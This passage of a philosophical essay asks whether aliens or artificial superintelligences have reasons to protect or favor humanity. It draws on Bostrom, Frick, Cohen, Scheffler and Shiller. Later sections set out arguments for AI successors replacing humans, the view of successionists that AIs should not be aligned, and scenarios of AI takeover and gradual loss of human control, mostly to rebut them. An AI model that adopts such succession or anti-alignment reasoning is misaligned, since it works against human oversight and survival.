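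It also fails if one side doesn't need the other. Suppose the alien's boat is fast enough to reach all three aliens in the time it would take to save the two humans. If both rescuers favor their own kind, one human and three aliens live. If each saves the other's kind, two humans and two aliens live. One fewer alien survives under cooperation, so loyalty is no longer self-defeating, which would require both sides to do worse by it than by cooperating. The aliens can ignore us. This is a serious weakness, since humans would most need protection from a species that had no use for our help.

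The stronger side might still worry about meeting someone stronger. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that an artificial superintelligence that treats humans well may hope for similar treatment from its own successor. This hope could encourage restraint, but the successor will have made no promise. The superintelligence's kindness to humans will protect it only if the successor cares how its predecessor behaved.

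### Acting on someone else's permission

Humans might ask a non-human to act on their behalf instead of making a pact. Suppose a hospital hires an alien medic, who then has one dose of painkiller for two patients, a human and an alien stranger. If a human medic may give the dose to the human, may the alien medic do so too?

In a passage quoted in *What We Owe to Ourselves*, the philosopher John Taurek imagines that C will die unless B loses an arm. B would be allowed to keep his arm if the choice were his. Taurek asks why I shouldn't be allowed to make the same choice for B.

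Parfit (1978) argues in *Innumerate ethics* that people may be allowed to put themselves or their friends first, but that an outside rescuer with nothing to lose has no such permission. The alien medic loses nothing whichever patient gets the dose, and neither patient is a friend. If human medics may favor humans because of a tie between them, the alien medic doesn't gain that permission just by working in the same hospital.

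But the medic's job may give it a reason of its own to favor humans. A babysitter should pull the child in her care out of the water before she saves a stranger's child, because she has taken responsibility for that child. If the alien medic has agreed to treat humans first, and the two patients are in equal pain, it could reasonably keep that agreement. If the alien patient's pain is much worse, the agreement may not justify treating the human first. Promising to do something wrong doesn't usually make it right, so someone would have to show that the medic would be free to favor the human even without the agreement.

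The same issue arises in the debate about self-defense. If someone is culpably trying to kill you, a stranger may usually defend you. Judith Jarvis Thomson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the justification "entirely impersonal," since the attacker no longer has a right not to be harmed. Any agent could act on it, so an alien bodyguard could defend humans against unjust attackers without deriving its permission from anyone else's.

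The innocent person falling down the well is different, because she hasn't lost her rights. If you may shoot her only because you may give your own life extra weight, a stranger might not be allowed to shoot her for you. Perhaps your loved ones may, since your life has a special importance for them too. Philosophers disagree about whether you could transfer such a permission to anyone else. Owners hand over a right when they lend someone their car, but it is harder to see how you could hand over the special importance your life has for you.

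Jonathan Quong is a leading defender of these prerogatives. His *Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm* begins with Thomson's famous case, in which music lovers have connected a sick violinist to your circulatory system while you were unable to object, and he will die unless he stays connected for nine months. Most people think you may disconnect him, even though he is innocent. Quong thinks this is permissible partly because you have a prerogative to put yourself first, and he thinks the case is relevantly similar to killing an innocent person in self-defense.

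Steinhoff (2016), in *Quong on Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm*, replies that the violinist may have no right to stay connected. People can lack a right without having done anything to forfeit it. Quong thinks that infringing someone's right calls for compensation, but Steinhoff points out that no Western legal system would let the violinist's dependents sue you for wrongful death. This makes the violinist case a doubtful example of a prerogative, though it doesn't refute prerogatives in general.

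The dispute also affects who may help you. If the violinist has no right against anyone to stay connected, a surgeon may disconnect him at your request, and so may an alien surgeon. If he has such a right and only your prerogative overrides it, the surgeon must somehow share your prerogative. It seems clear that a surgeon may help. So either Steinhoff is right about the violinist, or people can sometimes pass a permission to others by asking for help.

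Steinhoff's explanation could also apply to the hospital case. If neither patient has a right to the dose, the alien medic wrongs nobody by giving it to the human. But the medic would also wrong nobody by giving it to the alien, so under this explanation humans depend on what the medic wants or has agreed to do.

Things are harder when the threat to humans comes from someone trying to do the most good. In a case from the encyclopedia, an engineer is about to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one workman. The workman could stop this by throwing a grenade that would destroy the switch and kill the engineer. Philosophers disagree about what he may do:

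- Quong thinks he may kill the engineer, at least if this doesn't prevent the five from being saved.
- Jeff McMahan thinks he may not kill the engineer but may save himself by harmlessly jamming the switch.
- Helen Frowe thinks he may not even do that, because morality can't both require the engineer to turn the trolley and permit the workman to stop it.

Humans resisting Williams's benevolent aliens would be in a position like the workman's, if the aliens were right that removing humans would do more good than harm. On Quong's view, humans might be permitted to defend themselves after the aliens had achieved their aim, but it isn't clear that they may stop the aliens from achieving it. A third species that wanted to help the humans would need its own justification, because a human's prerogative to put their own life first doesn't extend to that species.

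### Bostrom's two instructions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what goals people should give an artificial agent far more intelligent than they are. One proposal, *moral rightness*, is for the agent to work out what is objectively right and do it. Haggstrom (2014) explains that Bostrom's major concern is that objective morality might not be in humanity's best interest. For instance, if pleasure is the only thing that matters, the right action might be to replace humans with something that can feel far more of it.

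Bostrom's other proposal, *moral permissibility*, leaves more room for what humans want. The agent would choose, from the actions morally permissible for it, one that humanity would prefer. Humanity's preferences here are what we would want if we knew more and had thought more carefully, an idea Bostrom takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Humanity would presumably prefer to survive, so the agent would keep us alive if morality allowed it to.

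The difference between the proposals depends on what morality permits *the agent* to do. Suppose an artificial medic has one dose for a human and an alien, and the alien's pain is slightly worse. Suppose also that equal consideration is the right way to compare pains, and that humanity would prefer the medic to treat the human. Told to do what is right, the medic treats the alien. Told to do what humanity would prefer within what is permissible, it might treat either:

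- If morality always requires the best outcome, treating the human is impermissible, and the two instructions lead to the same action.
- If every agent may sometimes do less than the best, the medic may treat the human.
- If humans may favor humans only because of a tie they share, a human medic may treat the human, but the artificial medic may not.

So even if every human may put humans first, an agent following Bostrom's second instruction might not be allowed to. Someone could reword the instruction to tell the agent to do whatever would be permissible for a *human* in its place. This might be enough for a machine that, like a crane, understands nothing, because the choice would belong to the humans who set it up. But an artificial agent that can recognize and act on moral reasons is in the same position as the alien medic. Rewording its instructions would change its behavior but wouldn't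 show that the new behavior is permissible.

The case that worries Bostrom most may not require a special permission to favor humans. If it is wrong for any agent to kill people to make room for greater pleasure, a superintelligence that correctly followed either instruction would leave us alive, whether or not it was allowed to favor us.

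## Reasons to protect humanity that do not rank humans higher

A superintelligence that spares people because killing them is wrong need not think that humans matter more than anyone else. Even if every defense of human priority fails, so that a man's pain matters no more than an octopus's and humans may not favor one another, the alien pilot still has reasons to keep away from the island. The islanders' interests count as much as anybody's, and if no agent may kill persons, the pilot may not kill them.

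### What equal consideration gives humans

Suppose 1,000 people live on the island and each has forty good years ahead. The low route would deprive them of 40,000 good years in total. The longer route would take a week from each of the 200 aliens on board, or about four years in total. Counted year for year, the islanders have 10,000 times as much to lose. The pilot could be badly wrong about how human and alien lives compare and still reach the right answer. Even if an alien's week were worth two human years, the islanders would have a hundred times as much to lose.

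The same arithmetic can go against humans. Suppose two islands are sinking and the pilot can evacuate only one. If 1,000 humans live on one and 3,000 aliens on the other, and everyone has forty good years left, equal consideration sends the ship to the aliens. It would send a human pilot there too. Humans could also lose to a much smaller group. If fifty aliens each had a thousand good years ahead, they would stand to lose 50,000 years between them, more than all the humans together. Nobody has ranked a human year below an alien year here. These aliens simply have more to lose. (Korsgaard, who denies that goods add up across creatures, would reject the whole calculation.)

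A strict ban on killing persons would forbid the pilot to kill the 1,000 humans to save the fifty aliens, but it wouldn't require the pilot to rescue anyone. A ban that covers only persons in the philosophical sense also leaves out newborns. Equal consideration includes them because they can suffer.

### Protecting humans and protecting humanity

An agent could protect every living human and still not care whether there are any humans in two hundred years. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone not to have children. Humanity dies out over the next 120 years, but nobody kills or coerces anyone. If the superintelligence used honest arguments, it is hard to say whom it wronged.

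Torres separates *Going Extinct*, the process, from *Being Extinct*, the state that follows. On *equivalence views*, extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about, so voluntary extinction needn't be bad. Torres holds an equivalence view. On *further-loss views*, something more is lost when there are no humans left. *Pro-extinctionists* think the world would be better without us, though almost all of them reject killing people to bring this about. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) criticizes Torres for relying on too few texts and never explaining why these are the main positions. That may be fair, but the distinction between the process and the state is useful however many positions there are.

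Extinction would also prevent future people from ever living. Torres cites Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion more people would be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a stable population and lifespans of a hundred years. An alien who thinks more happy lives make the world better would therefore have a very strong reason to keep humanity going. But happy alien lives would count equally, so if the planet could support twice as many aliens as humans, the same reason would favor replacing us.

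Many philosophers reject this way of counting. In an abstract on the Queen's University website, Owen Clifton mentions the common objection that we have reason to make people happy, not to make happy people. Clifton adds that a dystopia could contain more total happiness than a utopia, presumably by being much bigger, yet losing the dystopia wouldn't be terrible. Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity better explains why extinction would be bad. If it does, reasoning aliens could presumably supply that value too.

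### Frick on the value of humanity

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, looks for a reason that doesn't depend on the number of happy lives. Frick's answer is that humanity has *final value*, meaning value for its own sake and not only for what it leads to. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some things, such as natural wonders and great works of art, are valuable for their own sake.
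2. The right response to such a thing is often to preserve it, not to produce as much of it as possible. Someone who values blue whales wants the species to survive but needn't want as many whales as the sea can hold.
3. Humanity is valuable in this way too, because of its capacities for language, art, science and moral thought.
4. So we have a reason to sustain humanity, even if we have no reason to add happy people to the world.

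This lets Frick's reader keep the *intuition of neutrality*, the thought that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. John Broome objects that this neutrality is "greedy," because it can cancel out real harms. Suppose a policy makes everyone alive slightly worse off and also adds a million happy people. If adding people were neutral in the ordinary sense, the policy should be bad overall. But on the most natural version of the intuition, it may be neither better nor worse than doing nothing. Frick discusses Broome's objection at length, but the claim that humanity has final value doesn't depend on whether the objection can be answered.

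Frick's reason would also apply to an alien. It doesn't refer to *our* species, so if humanity is valuable in this way, any agent that can recognize value has a reason to want it to survive. The reason doesn't rank humans above anyone, since an alien civilization could be just as valuable. Korsgaard would ask whom humanity is valuable *to*, and an alien who agreed with her would not accept Frick's starting point.

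Even an alien who accepted it might not protect many of us. The paper *‘Humanity’* observes that people often talk about humanity as if it were "some corporate entity, independent of its constituent parts." An alien that cared only about this entity could let billions die as long as enough people survived to keep humanity going. It would need a separate reason, such as equal consideration, to save the others.

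What counts as survival is also unclear. If language, art and moral thought make humanity valuable, a different species that had them might seem to carry humanity on. Some writers define "humanity" so that it would. Torres quotes Nick Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life," which would include an intelligent machine that had killed all of us. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include our descendants, even non-biological ones, if their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, likewise asks why "us" couldn't include some artificial systems. These definitions may be sensible for some purposes, but a machine that promised to protect humanity in Bostrom's sense could keep its promise by protecting itself.

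### Cohen on keeping what we have

Frick's argument doesn't by itself cover the case where an alien could replace humanity with something even better. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Suppose a town has an old stone bridge worth 10 on some scale and could replace it with one worth 12. Someone who wants as much value as possible will replace the bridge, while Cohen's conservative will keep it. The bias isn't absolute, so the conservative might accept a replacement worth 100.

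According to a review of Cohen's book *Finding Oneself in the Other*, Cohen has three grounds for this bias:

- Something can have *personal value* because of its relationship to someone, as the bridge does for a couple who met on it.
- It can have *particular value*, which means that it deserves to be valued as the particular valuable thing it is, and not just for how much value it contains.
- We should accept some things as given, without treating everything as raw material for improvement.

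The alien has no history with us, so humanity has no personal value for it. Particular value is more promising. A visitor who has never seen the bridge before can appreciate it and see why it would be a shame to knock it down for a slightly better one. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen lists Cohen and Frick as philosophers who stress conserving what is valuable. Their ideas fit together well, since Frick explains why humanity is worth keeping and Cohen explains why it could still be worth keeping when something better is available.

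A skeptic could say that Cohen has only turned our fondness for what we know into a principle, without explaining why it should matter that something already exists. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three explanations of the conservative intuition and prefers *object-affecting conservatism*. Roughly, this is the view that we have reason to conserve valuable things because their destruction is bad for them. Knocking down the old bridge is bad for that bridge, whereas a bridge that nobody builds loses nothing. This is easier to accept for humans than for bridges, since humans can fare badly. It is less clear that the view applies when humanity dwindles by choice and no individual human is worse off. Applying it there would require showing that humanity itself can be harmed when no human is.

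Cohen's bias also applies to whatever exists at the time. An alien that arrives now has a reason to keep humanity. If it arrived after artificial beings had replaced us, it would have the same sort of reason to keep them, and no reason of this kind to bring us back.

### Scheffler and Lenman on why we care

In a Tanner lecture, Scheffler (2024) uses the word "afterlife" to mean other people's lives continuing after we die. Most people would be horrified to learn that an asteroid collision would kill everyone else thirty days after their own death, even though their own lives would be no shorter. Scheffler thinks that the survival of others matters to us in its own right, and that many of the things we do matter to us only because we are confident that people will live after us. For example, it would be hard to keep working on a cure for cancer that nobody would live to use.

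*Why worry about future generations?* (Scheffler 2018) gives four kinds of reasons for caring about the future. We love humanity, and we have an interest in our own activities remaining worthwhile. We also value things such as music and friendship, which involves wanting them to last. The fourth reason is a kind of reciprocity, because later generations depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for much of the meaning of what we do. All four rest on attachments we already have. According to Greaves's review of the book, Scheffler finds the broadly utilitarian account misleading because it makes concern for future generations look like purely a moral duty.

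According to an abstract of Lenman's *On becoming extinct* (2002), it doesn't matter from an impersonal point of view exactly when humanity dies out. But people want successors who will remember them and think about their work, much as they want children. Lenman considers this wish reasonable and even a central part of a good life. The wish has limits, since nobody should have children who are sure to suffer terribly just to have successors.

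Scheffler and Lenman describe humans' concern for humanity's future well, but a newly arrived alien would not share it. If Lenman is right, the alien would have no impersonal reason to regret humanity ending this century rather than a million years from now. It might respect our wish to have successors, but on Nagel's account that wish, like the wish for a statue, gives a reason only to those who have it.

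But the alien could come to share the concern. If it had spent years learning to play the cello, it would have the kind of reason Scheffler describes to want human music to continue. That reason might not require many humans, or any, if other aliens could learn the cello. An alien who loved human company would have a better reason to want humans to survive.

Some human projects could also interest an outsider. *Unfinished Business* develops Jonathan Bennett's idea that it would be unfortunate if humanity died out soon and left important work undone. Torres gives a complete scientific theory of the universe as an example, and quotes a writer who lists world peace. Aliens could complete the theory themselves, but only humans can make peace among humans, so an alien who thought this project mattered would have a reason to keep humanity alive long enough to attempt it.

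### Shiller's case for replacing us

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once we can make artificial creatures whose lives are much better than ours and who use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them. Shiller wants each generation to be smaller than the one before, without anyone killing people or stopping them from having children. The last humans would live in comfort alongside their artificial successors. Shiller leaves open whether this is a duty, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing" to do.

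The argument has four steps:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, but without our diseases and vices.
2. If we can make later generations far better off and the price we pay is comparatively small, we should do it, even though different individuals will then exist.
3. Handing our resources over to artificial creatures would make later generations far better off, and the price to us would be comparatively small.
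4. So we should replace ourselves with them.

Shiller defends the second step by comparing it with a widely accepted principle that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Heavy pollution, for example, is wrong even though it changes who is born, and the people who suffer from it would never have existed without it. The pollution doesn't make those people worse off, so that can't be why it is wrong. Shiller concludes that it must be wrong because it leads to less well-being than was possible, and that we should therefore also choose more well-being when we can.

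Shiller's case for replacement gives a unit of artificial well-being no more weight than a unit of ours. Suppose the same land and energy could support either 1,000 humans with a well-being of 50 each or 5,000 artificial creatures with 90 each. The totals are 50,000 and 450,000, even though everyone counts equally. But Singer's principle of equal consideration doesn't lead to replacement by itself, since it gives weight to interests that someone has, and creatures that nobody has built don't have any. A reader can therefore accept the principle and still reject Shiller's second step.

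Shiller considers three objections. If imperfection gives life some of its depth, designers could include the right amount, which evolution is unlikely to have produced by chance. To the proposal that we improve humans instead, Shiller replies that our bodies are hard to fix and need a lot of food and space. And if humans add to the world's diversity, artificial creatures could add more. At most, Shiller thinks, we would have a reason to keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. That reply should worry anyone who relies only on Frick, since a few thousand people on a reserve might be enough to preserve the species, though perhaps not its cities, languages and orchestras. Whether Frick's argument supports keeping more humans than that depends on which of these make humanity valuable.

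Shiller then asks what irreplaceable value we might have, and can think only of our naturalness, which seems an arbitrary thing to prize. Cohen's conservative doesn't need to identify an irreplaceable feature. He wants to keep the old bridge even though a new one may be able to have all the same features. This is a good answer to a proposal for modest improvement, but Shiller is offering a utopia. Since Cohen's bias isn't absolute, a conservative has to decide how large an improvement would be enough to justify replacing us.

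If much of what we do matters to us only because humans will follow, as Scheffler's work suggests, then knowing that none will could make the last generations' lives much worse. Shiller answers that the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* gives this some support, suggesting that "human-like" artificial beings could provide the kind of afterlife that Scheffler has in mind. That probably depends on how people came to feel about them. Successors who love music might delight a composer, but a cancer researcher might not be consoled by successors who can't get the disease.

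Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias, like favoring one's own race. But Shiller also suggests that the argument can be taken as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. Skeptics can deny that artificial minds are possible, that we could ever recognize one, that anything could replace what is valuable in us, or that we owe much to future generations. Shiller finds doubts about artificial minds very reasonable but warns that they do not answer the moral question. That is right, because better evidence about consciousness could remove those doubts, and a skeptic who relied only on them would have no objection left.

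An outsider couldn't use Shiller's argument to justify exterminating us, or even replacing us against our wishes. It could try to persuade us, like the superintelligence in Torres's story. And if people chose to die out, Shiller's argument gives the outsider no reason to regret their choice.

### The debate about successors since 2024

In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose artificial successors for a much narrower case, in which Earth becomes completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life like us. We might then create silicon-based beings with human-like thinking, so that something of what we value survives. In a commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler calls this a new twist on Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky's suggestion that replacing humans with artificial successors could be desirable. Erler thinks trying to avoid extinction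 would be more helpful. In *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça reply that trying to avoid extinction is compatible with their view, since human life is "full of value."

Torres cites Vilaça and Lavazza's proposal while objecting to "digital eugenics." Vilaça answers that he and Lavazza never argued for eliminating biological life or replacing humanity. He is right, because in their scenario humans are doomed anyway, so making successors takes nothing away from us. Someone can agree that successors are better than nothing without ranking them above humans.

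*The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes a symposium of "AI successionists," who do want a replacement. They think that AIs could become our moral superiors and that it would be wrong to hold them back or align them with human values. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Unlike Shiller's argument, which appeals to better lives, theirs appeals to better characters. But being morally better than someone doesn't usually entitle you to take their place. A saint, for example, has no special claim to the neighbors' house.

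The forum post *Alignment and succession* presents a dilemma for people who oppose humanity's replacement. If they say what makes things valuable, something other than humans might have more of it, and then they seem to have a reason to give way. If they say instead that everyone should just pursue their own desires, AI researchers will build powerful AIs, which will pursue their own desires and take over. The post adds that a rule against aggression may not help, because humans could gradually lose control without anyone violating their property rights.

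Cohen can answer the first half of the dilemma, because one can say what makes something valuable and still have a reason to keep it when something better is available. The point about gradual loss of control is harder to answer. A ban on killing doesn't stop anyone from outcompeting us. Equal consideration requires counting the harm to people who lose their livelihoods, but large enough gains to others could still justify the change.

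Another post, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests that succession appeals to people partly because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and seeing our replacement as heroic or inevitable is a relief. This may be true of some successionists, and Shiller may be right that some of their opponents are only attached to their own kind, but neither explanation settles which side is right.

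### Promises, gratitude and upbringing

An outsider may also have its own ties to humans, such as a promise or a debt, and these don't require both parties to belong to the same species. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), lists keeping promises, repairing wrongs and showing gratitude among our basic duties. If the alien pilot promised the islanders that it would keep away, its reason to do so refers to its *own* promise, so its shipmates, who promised nothing, don't have that reason.

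Ross also indicates how strong a promise is. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would do 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do 1,001 units of good for someone else. Ross thinks breaking it would plainly be wrong. But he also thinks that someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise to prevent a serious accident. So a promise to the islanders could settle the matter when the other side has about as much at stake, or somewhat more, but it probably wouldn't justify leaving 3,000 aliens to drown so that the pilot could save 1,000 humans.

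Gratitude and upbringing are less definite reasons. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that he owes them obedience because they brought him into the world, raised him and educated him, and because he agreed to obey them by choosing to stay. Humans might make a similar argument to an artificial agent they had built and taught. Jane English argued against this reasoning in a 1979 essay on what grown children owe their parents. Children don't ask for what their parents give them, so English thinks they owe no debt for it. She thinks they should help their parents because of the love or friendship between them, and that this duty ends if the friendship does.

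If English is right, an artificial agent doesn't owe us anything merely because we made it. That seems correct, since a farmer who breeds a pig for slaughter has no claim on the pig's thanks. Gratitude also usually depends on goodwill. A company that builds an agent to make money may not have meant to benefit it, and the millions of people whose writing taught it to speak mostly didn't know they were helping. The agent would have more reason to be grateful to people who had treated it well when they didn't have to. Humans who want to rely on its gratitude should consider how they treat it.

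Such ties also tend to be with particular people. Superman was raised by a human couple, so he has strong reasons to look after them and perhaps the town where he grew up. He has no such tie to a stranger on another continent. He might care about the stranger because his parents would want him to, but then the stranger's protection depends on his parents. Or he might have come to love humanity as a whole, which would give him reasons much like the ones Scheffler thinks we have. That love could lead him to save a human over an equally needy member of a third species. But like ties among humans, it would presumably strengthen his reasons to help us much more than it would excuse him for harming anyone else.

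A promise can cover more than gratitude does, because whoever makes it decides what it covers. An alien could promise to help humans first in close cases, or to make sure that humanity survives, which equal consideration alone might not require. The promise would bind only those who made it, so an artificial agent's successors would have to make the promise themselves. The people who receive a promise can usually release the one who made it, so if humans later freely decided to have no more children, they could release the alien from its promise to keep humanity going.
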